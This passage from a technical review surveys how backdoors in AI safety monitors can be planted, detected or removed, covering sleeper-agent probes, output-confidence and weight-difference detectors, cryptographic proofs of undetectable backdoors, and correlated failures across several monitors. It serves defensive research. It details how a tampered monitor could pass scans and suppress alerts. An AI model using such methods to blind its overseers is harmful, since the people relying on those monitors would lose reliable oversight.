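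The sleeper agents test was better designed in this respect. It compared coding questions with and without the trigger, and also included non-coding questions with the trigger, which the model answered normally. These non-coding questions got low scores, so the direction tracked whether the model was about to misbehave and not merely which year the prompt gave.

### Why the backdoors were so easy to see

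When MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the same method to Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the prompts at all. But almost any sensible direction worked on the sleeper agents. Pairs built on questions that had an obviously true answer and no connection to danger reached 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although a defender without triggered examples could not have known which one to pick.

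A little under halfway through the backdoored network, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated questions containing the backdoor trigger from ordinary ones. The team warns that this may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show such an obvious sign.

The warning applies less to a tampered monitor, since someone would have planted that backdoor too. But a saboteur who used only a few dozen poisoned examples might leave a much weaker signal in the activations than Anthropic's researchers, who were not trying to hide anything.

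Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried two probes of the same kind on a chat model that another team had backdoored through poisoned human feedback. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but only partly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The statements used for the probes contrasted cheerful with nasty language and usual with unusual speech, so this was not a repeat of the original experiment. The result still suggests that a probe can easily pick up the wrong distinction. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless describes probes as valuable safety filters, because a filter only has to detect the danger, not explain the mechanism behind it.

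A probe that picked up harmfulness instead of the trigger would be a serious problem on a monitor, because monitors are built to separate harmful from harmless content. A probe that reads the right answer from the activations might work better. MacDiarmid and colleagues cite earlier work on "quirky" models, which researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions wrongly whenever a keyword was present. Probes could read the right answer from these models' activations even when the models gave the wrong one.

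A monitor with a backdoor behaves much like a quirky model. The monitor's developer could train a probe on its middle layers to predict whether a text is dangerous, then investigate any text that the probe scores as dangerous but the monitor passes. This method would fail if the trigger took effect before the layer that the probe reads, or if the probe's own training data contained the poisoned examples.

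Detectors built for chat models may not work on monitors unless they are adapted. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested one called BEAT, which joins a suspicious text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. The test model had a backdoor that changed a classification label, as a backdoor in a monitor would. BEAT did not detect it reliably because the trigger did not affect refusals.

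### Unusual confidence in the output

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's output to detect backdoors that make it write one fixed sentence. If a tenth of 10,000 training examples contain that sentence and training passes through the data three times, the model trains on the sentence 3,000 times and on each ordinary example only three times. It then writes the sentence with almost no uncertainty, which Microsoft's scanner measures as low entropy. ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99 and stops the answer when the count exceeds ten.

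The team tested the method on three models, three datasets and five types of trigger. For each combination of model and dataset, it caught between 94% and 99.8% of triggered inputs on average. It added almost nothing to the running time. Triggers made of a writing style or a sentence structure were not particularly hard to detect, since the method doesn't examine the input. The average false positive rates were less impressive, ranging from 1.4% to 18.6%. The highest rate was for Qwen on a set of multiple-choice questions, and the team suspects that Qwen had already trained on similar ones.

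Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for all these models, so the results, like those for Microsoft's scanner, may not carry over to a backdoor planted with a few dozen poisoned examples. ConfGuard also detects a backdoor only while it is in use. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) found that ConfGuard missed a dormant backdoor and caught the same one after it became active.

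Like BAIT, ConfGuard is no help with a monitor that returns a single label. It might be useful on a judge that writes out its reasons, provided the backdoor made the judge give the same explanation every time.

### Comparing a monitor with its base model

Zhong and Raghunathan start from what fine-tuning changed. In each layer they take the two weight matrices whose outputs feed directly into the activations that later layers read. For each matrix they compute

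ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into parts and orders them by size. In each part, v_i is a pattern in the matrix's input, u_i is the direction the change adds to the activations when the pattern occurs, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. If fine-tuning taught the model to react strongly to a trigger, that reaction should appear among the first few u_i.

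The detector keeps the 20 strongest directions from each matrix. As ordinary conversations run through the model, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity (a measure of alignment from −1 to 1) between each direction and the activations. It then flags any input containing a token whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's recorded range.

On any one direction, a new ordinary input has a 1/n chance of being the highest of n inputs and the same chance of being the lowest, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 29 monitored layers has 1,160 directions, so 50,000 inputs would give a bound of about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%.

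In eight of the nine setups tested, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, which would have stretched the normal range to include them. That seems to explain only part of the shortfall, because when they repeated the experiment with other words, the share flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 70%.

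The approach suits monitors because a monitor's developer usually has both sets of weights. It also doesn't require triggered examples or a collection of reference models. However, Zhong and Raghunathan included the trigger in half of the training examples for the models they fine-tuned themselves, so the results don't show how well the method would find a backdoor planted with very few triggered examples.

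Subtracting the base model's weights cancels out any backdoor that was already in the base model, because both sets of weights contain it. TrojAI's subtraction of a reference model has the same limitation. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on a model's weights without subtracting anything. It detected every triggered input on some models and did little better than chance on others.

Like weight analysis in TrojAI, simpler weight comparisons may get worse as models grow. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) summarised the change in the weights with a single statistic, which had an AUC of 1.000 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

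### An independent comparison

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran several of these comparisons on the same models. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, training one of them in two ways. For each of these six cases, they also trained a second version that left as little trace as possible on ordinary text, giving 12 settings in total. They turned each of the directions from *Watch the Weights* into a ranked list of words, but did not test that paper's live detector. A method did well if a word naming the hidden behaviour came near the top.

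The table gives the rank of that word among 72,558 for two of the backdoors. One made the model repeat a fixed reply, and the other made it bring up whales.

| What the method compares | Fixed reply | Fixed reply, little trace | Whales | Whales, little trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, read directly | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, allowing for later layers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
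| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | over 8,500 |

The second row uses an estimate of how the later layers transform a direction before it reaches the output. This version ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Two of the five backdoors were triggered by a topic, which made little difference because the method looks for the behaviour. But Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that other changes to a model could hide a backdoor from the weight comparisons but not from the other two methods. No single method worked on every variant, so a developer has reason to run more than one. Zhong and Raghunathan add that one way of defeating their method would make the difference from the base model suspiciously large, which a developer could check for.

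The most useful part of the study for monitors may be its controls, which were trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, triggers included, but always with the normal answer. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, the weight comparison returned words such as "sorry" and "illegal" for the control as well. These words reflected a change in how the model refuses, which any safety training would cause. A monitor's fine-tuning is entirely about harm, so finding words about harm would not show whether it had a backdoor.

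A developer checking a monitor for a backdoor knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers by ranking every token by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to it. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. However, it ranked just as high in the controls, which had also learned to recognise it, so a developer would still have to test the leading candidates on dangerous texts.

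Testing whether a candidate trigger activates the backdoor can reject one that is close to the real trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied another method to an open reproduction of a sleeper agent and found several phrases related in meaning to the trigger, but none activated the backdoor. A person reading those phrases might still have guessed what to try next.

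### Who checks the detector?

Someone could also tamper with the detector that watches a monitor. *ServeGuard* (2026) observes that the detectors it reviews all need a reference, whether known behaviour, known data or a population of other models. *TraceGuard* (2026), for example, is a language model fine-tuned on 4,000 generated records to find backdoors in other models' reasoning. Anyone able to poison a monitor's training data could try to poison these records too, and another fine-tuned model watching TraceGuard would have the same weakness.

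Adding a detector still helps if tampering with it takes separate access or more effort, for example because it uses different data. If the detector is trained on the monitor's own fine-tuning set, the poisoned examples labelled harmless will teach both of them to ignore the trigger. The weight comparison needs no data to find its directions, but its normal ranges are calculated from traffic, so a trigger in that traffic counts as normal. If the developer calibrates it on conversations from another source, an attacker has to gain access to both datasets.

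A detector can also be simple enough to check by hand. Anthropic's first probe was trained on two short sentences, too little text to hide a poisoned example. Anyone with the model can recompute the probe's direction and confirm that it matches the one in use. Subtracting one set of weights from another can be checked the same way. Checking these detectors doesn't require another detector, but using the probe still requires trusting the model under suspicion, because the probe's direction is computed from that model's activations.

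Having an outside team build the backdoor check protects against an insider, who would then need an accomplice or access to both teams' systems. The outside team would need the monitor's weights to build a probe or compare weights, and many companies would hesitate to share them. The team should also avoid using the monitor's base model and data suppliers, because one compromised source could affect both the monitor and the check.

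Each extra detector also adds false alarms. The detector proposed in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, which reads activations layer by layer, cut the attack success rate on a Qwen model to 0.9% but wrongly flagged 15.2% of ordinary inputs. At that rate, a million harmless exchanges would produce 152,000 alerts about the monitor. By comparison, Anthropic's 2026 system flagged about 500 exchanges per million in its trial.

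## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no detector can find certain backdoors if some standard assumptions of cryptography are true. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, and sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. A company that buys a safety monitor is in the same position as the bank.

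### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares honest training, which produces only a model, with dishonest training, which also produces a secret key. Whoever holds the key can flip the model's verdict on any input by altering the input slightly. This alteration is the trigger, and it may be different for every input.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honest model)| is negligible.

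"Efficient" rules out tests that would take far too long to run, such as trying every possible key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. A test that wrongly flags 10% of honest models would therefore catch barely more than 10% of backdoored ones. In TrojAI's terms, its AUC would be about 0.5. The backdoored model must also be as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would distinguish them.

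### When the tester can only ask questions

The first theorem concerns a tester who can send inputs to the model and see its answers, but cannot see its weights. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but producing a valid one requires the secret key, even for someone who has seen many valid signatures on other messages.

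In the proof, the trigger is a valid signature. The model answers normally unless the input contains one, so a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. If a random guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being valid, a tester who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding a valid signature. Cleverer search doesn't help either, because the model also answers normally when a signature is almost valid.

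This theorem covers any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

A tester who can read the weights might detect the backdoor by examining the network's structure, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures. But they proved that even this tester could not find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so trigger inversion would fail against such a backdoor.

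Further training might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed that a dishonest trainer can build any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged. But a buyer who fine-tuned such a monitor would see that the weights had stayed the same.

### When the tester can read the weights

The second theorem is stronger for the attacker, because a tester who sees all the weights and the training data still cannot tell whether there is a backdoor. However, it covers far fewer models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer. That layer's weights are random numbers, and training changes only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers.

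The rigged numbers contain a hidden pattern. Finding it would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable and have used as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar theorem covers another common type of network with one hidden layer. It assumes that no efficient method can solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of very noisy data.

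*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a weakness in the lattice version. Someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than those the key provides. The same search must also work on honestly trained networks of this type, or it could be used to detect the backdoor. The theorem still holds, but the key gives its holder no special power, because anyone can fool the model without it.

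Their own construction avoids this problem and extends to deep networks. The key lets its holder find pairs of different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output, which could cause a false negative in a monitor. Without the key, finding such pairs is provably hard under standard assumptions. The backdoor is also undetectable in a stronger sense, because even unlimited computing power helps the tester very little. If the theorem's bound were 5% for a particular network, a test that wrongly flagged 10% of honest models could catch at most 15% of backdoored ones.

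The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must be fixed, random and compress the input, the later layers must neither enlarge nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Text can meet the last condition, but a monitor built on a language model fails the first, because developers normally train every layer.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 result is also limited because it requires honest weights to follow a known random distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a trained language model. This makes impossibility harder to prove, but it also makes detection harder, because a detector has no exact description of normal weights to compare with those of a suspect monitor.

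### Extensions towards language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result for visible weights to neural networks in general by changing what counts as honest training. In this setting, an honest supplier trains a model and then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. A supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. A backdoored model obfuscated the same way is then indistinguishable from a clean one.

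The proof relies on a cryptographic tool, indistinguishability obfuscation. Given any two programs of similar size that behave identically, it produces versions that no efficient test can tell apart. Cryptographers have constructed it from well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow to use on a real model.

The proof for language models needs a further assumption. The method for ordinary networks hides the trigger in tiny numerical changes to the input, but a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that a function exists that can hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text. They do not build one, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

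Other researchers have tried to build cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this does not make a backdoor fully undetectable to a tester who can see the weights. The table summarises what the main theorems cover.

| Theorem | What the tester sees | Models covered | Main assumption |
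|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, first theorem | answers only | any | one-way functions |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, second theorem | weights and training data | one hidden layer of random weights | lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | weights | networks obfuscated before release | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
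| Bogdanov and colleagues | weights | deep networks with a fixed random first layer | lattice problems are hard (only for keeping others from using the backdoor) |

No theorem in the table covers a monitor fine-tuned from an ordinary language model if the tester can read its weights. The theorems therefore leave open whether someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a monitor.

### Attackers who can only supply examples

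All these theorems assume the attacker controls the training process or the finished model. An insider or contractor who can only slip poisoned examples into a dataset has much less power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspected that poisoning would be detectable, because methods such as spectral signatures can find it. This is weak evidence that poisoning a monitor would be detectable, because those methods are likely to work poorly when only a few dozen examples are poisoned.

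*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a better argument, though for a narrower claim. Suppose an attacker can influence the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger equally well. If the rule for what counts as a trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training fails too. An attacker who plants a rule by poisoning therefore cannot rely on its complexity to keep the defender from learning it.

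Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together on the rule that was easy to learn. Both stayed at chance on the other rule, which was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem is to solve.

The result concerns reconstructing a trigger from labelled examples, which the defender must first obtain. It does not cover discovering that a backdoor exists, or attackers who design the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret. For a monitor, it would be most useful after a developer has found some poisoned examples. A developer who found 50 in the training data could train a recogniser on them, with ordinary examples for contrast, and use it to search past traffic for exchanges that the monitor wrongly passed.

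### Recognising a trigger at run time

The impossibility proofs concern a tester who has a model but no triggered input. Once the attacker uses the backdoor, the defender has the triggered input too, and that extra information can make detection possible. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this situation as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
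2. Chance picks an input x* from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which it is. The defender can see the function's full description.

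If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender often couldn't tell the backdoored monitor from the original. For example, if two monitors agree on everything except one text about fertiliser, nothing in either monitor shows which is the original. Choosing the trigger at random, after the attacker has committed to the original monitor f, breaks this symmetry. A monitor's developer can also break it by having a person read the text and compare the verdict with the written policy, an option the game leaves out.

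The defender predicts what the original function would have output on the suspect input. To do this, the defender labels a small random sample of other inputs with the suspect function and predicts the output from those labeled examples. After repeating this with many fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's actual output.

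Small samples help because most of them miss the tampering. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 inputs has at most about an 18% chance of including one on which f* and f disagree. But the samples must also be large enough to learn from, and a more flexible class needs more examples. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way.

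Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can succeed almost every time exactly when ε, the share of inputs the tampering affects, is small compared with 1/(VC dimension). With the constants in their proof, a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of 1 in 10,000 give an error rate of about 1.5%. At the same ε, a VC dimension of 1,000 would make the guarantee worthless. Large neural networks have very large VC dimensions, so the guarantee would be useful only if the tampering affected an extremely small share of inputs.

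That result also ignores computing time, and the general method is far too slow to run. A fast defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Under those assumptions, an attacker can hide the change so well that a defender who has the complete circuit and the triggered input does hardly better than guessing.

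For decision trees, a defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, each extra question halves the share of inputs that get that far, so a change that affects very few inputs requires a very deep leaf. The defender only needs to check how deep the suspect input goes. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions down.

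Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its output. Detectors that read a monitor's activations are meant to do something similar, but no comparable proof supports them. A real saboteur would also usually choose the trigger, which the game forbids.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Its methods need only the ability to query the model, so they can work even on backdoors that nobody can detect.

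If a model is right on nearly all inputs but may be wrong on the one that matters, the defender can run it on random related inputs and work out the answer from those outputs. This idea comes from work in the 1980s on self-correcting programs.

Suppose the correct score for an input with two features, a and b, is 2a + 3b. The defender knows that the score is linear but not what the coefficients are. For the input (1, 2), the correct score is 8, but a backdoor makes the model return 0. The defender ignores that answer and queries two other points on a straight line through the input:

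- At (3, 3), the model returns 15.
- At (5, 4), the model returns 22.

The score rises by 7 for each step along the line, so one step back from (3, 3) gives 15 − 7 = 8.

One of the queried points could also be corrupted, so the defender repeats the procedure with new points and takes the median. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each estimate has at most a 2% chance of using a wrong answer. The median of three independent estimates can be wrong only if at least two of them used a wrong answer, which happens at most about 0.1% of the time.

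The defender has to choose the points so that each, taken alone, looks like a random draw from all inputs. The attacker then can't corrupt many of the likely query points without making the model noticeably less accurate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had instead proposed averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations can be. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that an attacker can make the model wrong on a chosen input and on all the inputs near it.

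The number of queries does not grow with the number of features, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch needs a number of labelled examples that grows at least in proportion to it. However, extrapolating magnifies small errors. In the basic method, the magnification is proportional to the number of features, so a model with 1,000 features would have to be very precise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

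This defence works only if the correct answers follow a simple known pattern, and the harmfulness of text does not. The scores of two random messages can't be used to calculate whether a third is dangerous. A simple probe's linearity doesn't help, because a trigger could change the activations before the probe reads them. The nearest practical equivalent might be to have a monitor judge several paraphrases of a message. This could defeat a trigger made of particular words, but a trigger based on topic would survive, just as averaging over nearby inputs fails when those inputs are corrupted too.

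### What a buyer can infer from a clean scan

If a buyer can only query a supplier's monitor, a scan that finds nothing is no evidence against a signature-based backdoor. The first theorem applies to any model and rests on an assumption that few cryptographers doubt. The scan could still catch a cruder backdoor, such as one triggered by a single common word.

A buyer who has the weights can learn more. In the earlier example, one monitor in 100 has a backdoor, and the scan catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.11%. If half of the possible backdoors were undetectable, the scan would flag those no more often than it flags clean monitors, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 0.56%.

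The figure of half is probably too pessimistic for a monitor made by ordinary fine-tuning, since no one has proved that such a monitor can contain an undetectable backdoor. It would be more reasonable for a monitor that the supplier had obfuscated, which is a good reason to refuse one. The 90% figure is optimistic for triggers that are topics or styles. A clean scan mainly rules out the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been tested on.

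The buyer can also ask for proof that the supplier trained the monitor as agreed. Cryptographic methods exist for this, but they require much more computation than the training. The buyer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or verify where they came from, since a few of the backdoor constructions tamper only with these numbers. If the supplier will share the data and the training code, the buyer can instead retrain the monitor from a trusted base model. This would remove a backdoor that the supplier had put directly into the weights, but not one that came from poisoned examples in the shared data.

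## Whether different monitors fail independently

A clean scan cannot rule out every backdoor, so a developer may want a safeguard that works even if someone has tampered with a monitor. One option is to have several monitors check every exchange and let any one of them block it. An attacker then has to plant a backdoor in every monitor and put all the triggers into the same message. How much harder this makes an attack depends on whether the monitors fail independently, meaning that a backdoor in one does not make a backdoor in another more likely.

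### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose each of three monitors has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three have one is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a poisoned base model from which the developer made all three. There is then a 0.5% chance that this cause gives all three a backdoor at once. The other causes are still independent and leave each monitor with a risk of about 4.5%. The chance that all three have a backdoor becomes

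0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452³ ≈ 0.51%,

or about one in 200. This is some 40 times higher than before, although no single monitor has become riskier. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

Adding monitors barely reduces the chance that all of them have a backdoor when most of that chance comes from a shared cause. Ten monitors made from the same base model would still all have a backdoor about 0.5% of the time. Keeping three monitors and halving the risk from the shared cause would reduce that to about 0.26%.

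If anything, the calculation understates the importance of shared causes. Three unrelated attackers would choose different triggers, and none of them would know all three, but a single poisoned base model could make every monitor respond to the same trigger.

More monitors also give attackers more places to tamper. If each of three monitors independently has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. A backdoor does little harm while any other monitor can still raise an alert. It matters much more in a sequence like Anthropic's, where the larger classifier receives only what the probe escalates, or under a majority vote, where backdoors in two of the three monitors are enough to suppress an alert.

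### A compiler with a hidden backdoor

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a similar problem in software, a backdoor in a compiler. A compiler turns the source code people write into the machine code computers run. When Thompson's compiler processed the login program, it added a secret way in. When it processed a new version of itself, it added the instructions for making both changes to the new compiler. *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"*, a short summary of the lecture, points out that the compiler's source code would never show the changes.

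Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that no amount of checking source code protects against an untrusted program. Thompson added that such faults become harder to detect at lower levels of a system, such as a chip's microcode.

The closest parallel for monitors is a helper model that passes on a backdoor through the training data. The developer could read the written policy and the training code without finding anything wrong.

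Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered Thompson with a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, the test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave exactly as the source code prescribes, although its machine code will look different.
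2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, both files were compiled from the same source code by compilers that behave identically, so they should match exactly. A hidden backdoor like Thompson's would make them differ. The second compiler may have other faults, as long as it doesn't add the same backdoor when it compiles this source code. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways.

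Exact comparison works for compilers because the source code and the compiler's behaviour together determine every bit of the output. Training a network usually involves random numbers, a random order of examples and small rounding differences between chips, so two untampered runs on the same data produce different weights and slightly different verdicts. There is also no specification that defines the correct verdict for every text.

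Ordinary disagreements between monitors without backdoors can easily hide a backdoor. The monitor in the earlier example made 59 mistakes on 10,000 items. If a second one made 59 different mistakes, the two would disagree on 118 items, or 11,800 in a million at the same rate. Five messages with a trigger would raise that to 11,805.

A developer can get closer to Wheeler's test by recording the random numbers, the order of the data and the hardware, then repeating the training exactly. Matching weights would show that the deployed monitor came from the recorded training run, so the comparison would expose an insider who had swapped in another model. But the repeated run would also reproduce any backdoor that came from the data or the base model. Wheeler's test has the same limit, since it shows only that a compiler matches its source code, which may itself be harmful. Programmers can check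 source code by reading it, but nobody can read a base model's weights in the same way.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using a two-version system to control wing flaps, and the Swedish railways were using one for signals. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

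*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and they were not allowed to discuss the task. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

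Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. They did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

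Splitting the work between universities did not prevent this, as all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. Some shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. For example, three points lie on a line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case.

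Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, and three of his former students objected. In the passages that Knight and Leveson quote, they called the work a casual classroom exercise on a small problem with inadequate testing. They conjectured that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults.

Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that the 200 tests came after the students' own testing and served only as an entrance check. UCLA's main counterexample counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, even though two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

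Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. They report that the analysis, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations which assume independence can be too optimistic. The two sides were partly arguing about a claim they had not made, that having several versions is useless.

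Testing cannot show whether monitors fail independently when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. To confirm that two monitors both miss only one dangerous text in a million, a developer would need several million dangerous texts.

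### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They made 69 attempts, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the entrance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million further tests.

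Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The main reason for the overlap was a geometry mistake that agents from several companies made in all three languages. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Over half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which any two better programs could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, presumably because two of their members shared the geometry mistake. Diversity therefore helped most against a fault that only one program had.

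### Correlated errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. On another, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Some of this agreement is probably due to the questions, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others.

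On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company increased how often models agreed when they were wrong by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture increased it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company added only about 2 points, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5. A developer who buys leading models from two companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

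This measure doesn't carry over directly to monitors. A monitor usually has two possible verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that, for two labels and without the models' probabilities, reduces to

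κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. Independent errors give 0 and identical errors give 1.

Suppose two monitors each miss 50 of 1,000 dangerous texts. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same two or three texts. If they both miss the same 30 instead, their observed agreement (c_obs) is 0.96, the agreement expected under independence (c_exp) is 0.905, and κ is about 0.58. The second monitor then catches 20 of the first one's 50 misses, compared with the 47 or 48 expected under independence.

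Goel and colleagues applied their full measure, which also uses the models' probabilities, to 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Its cause is unclear, but question difficulty explained little of it.

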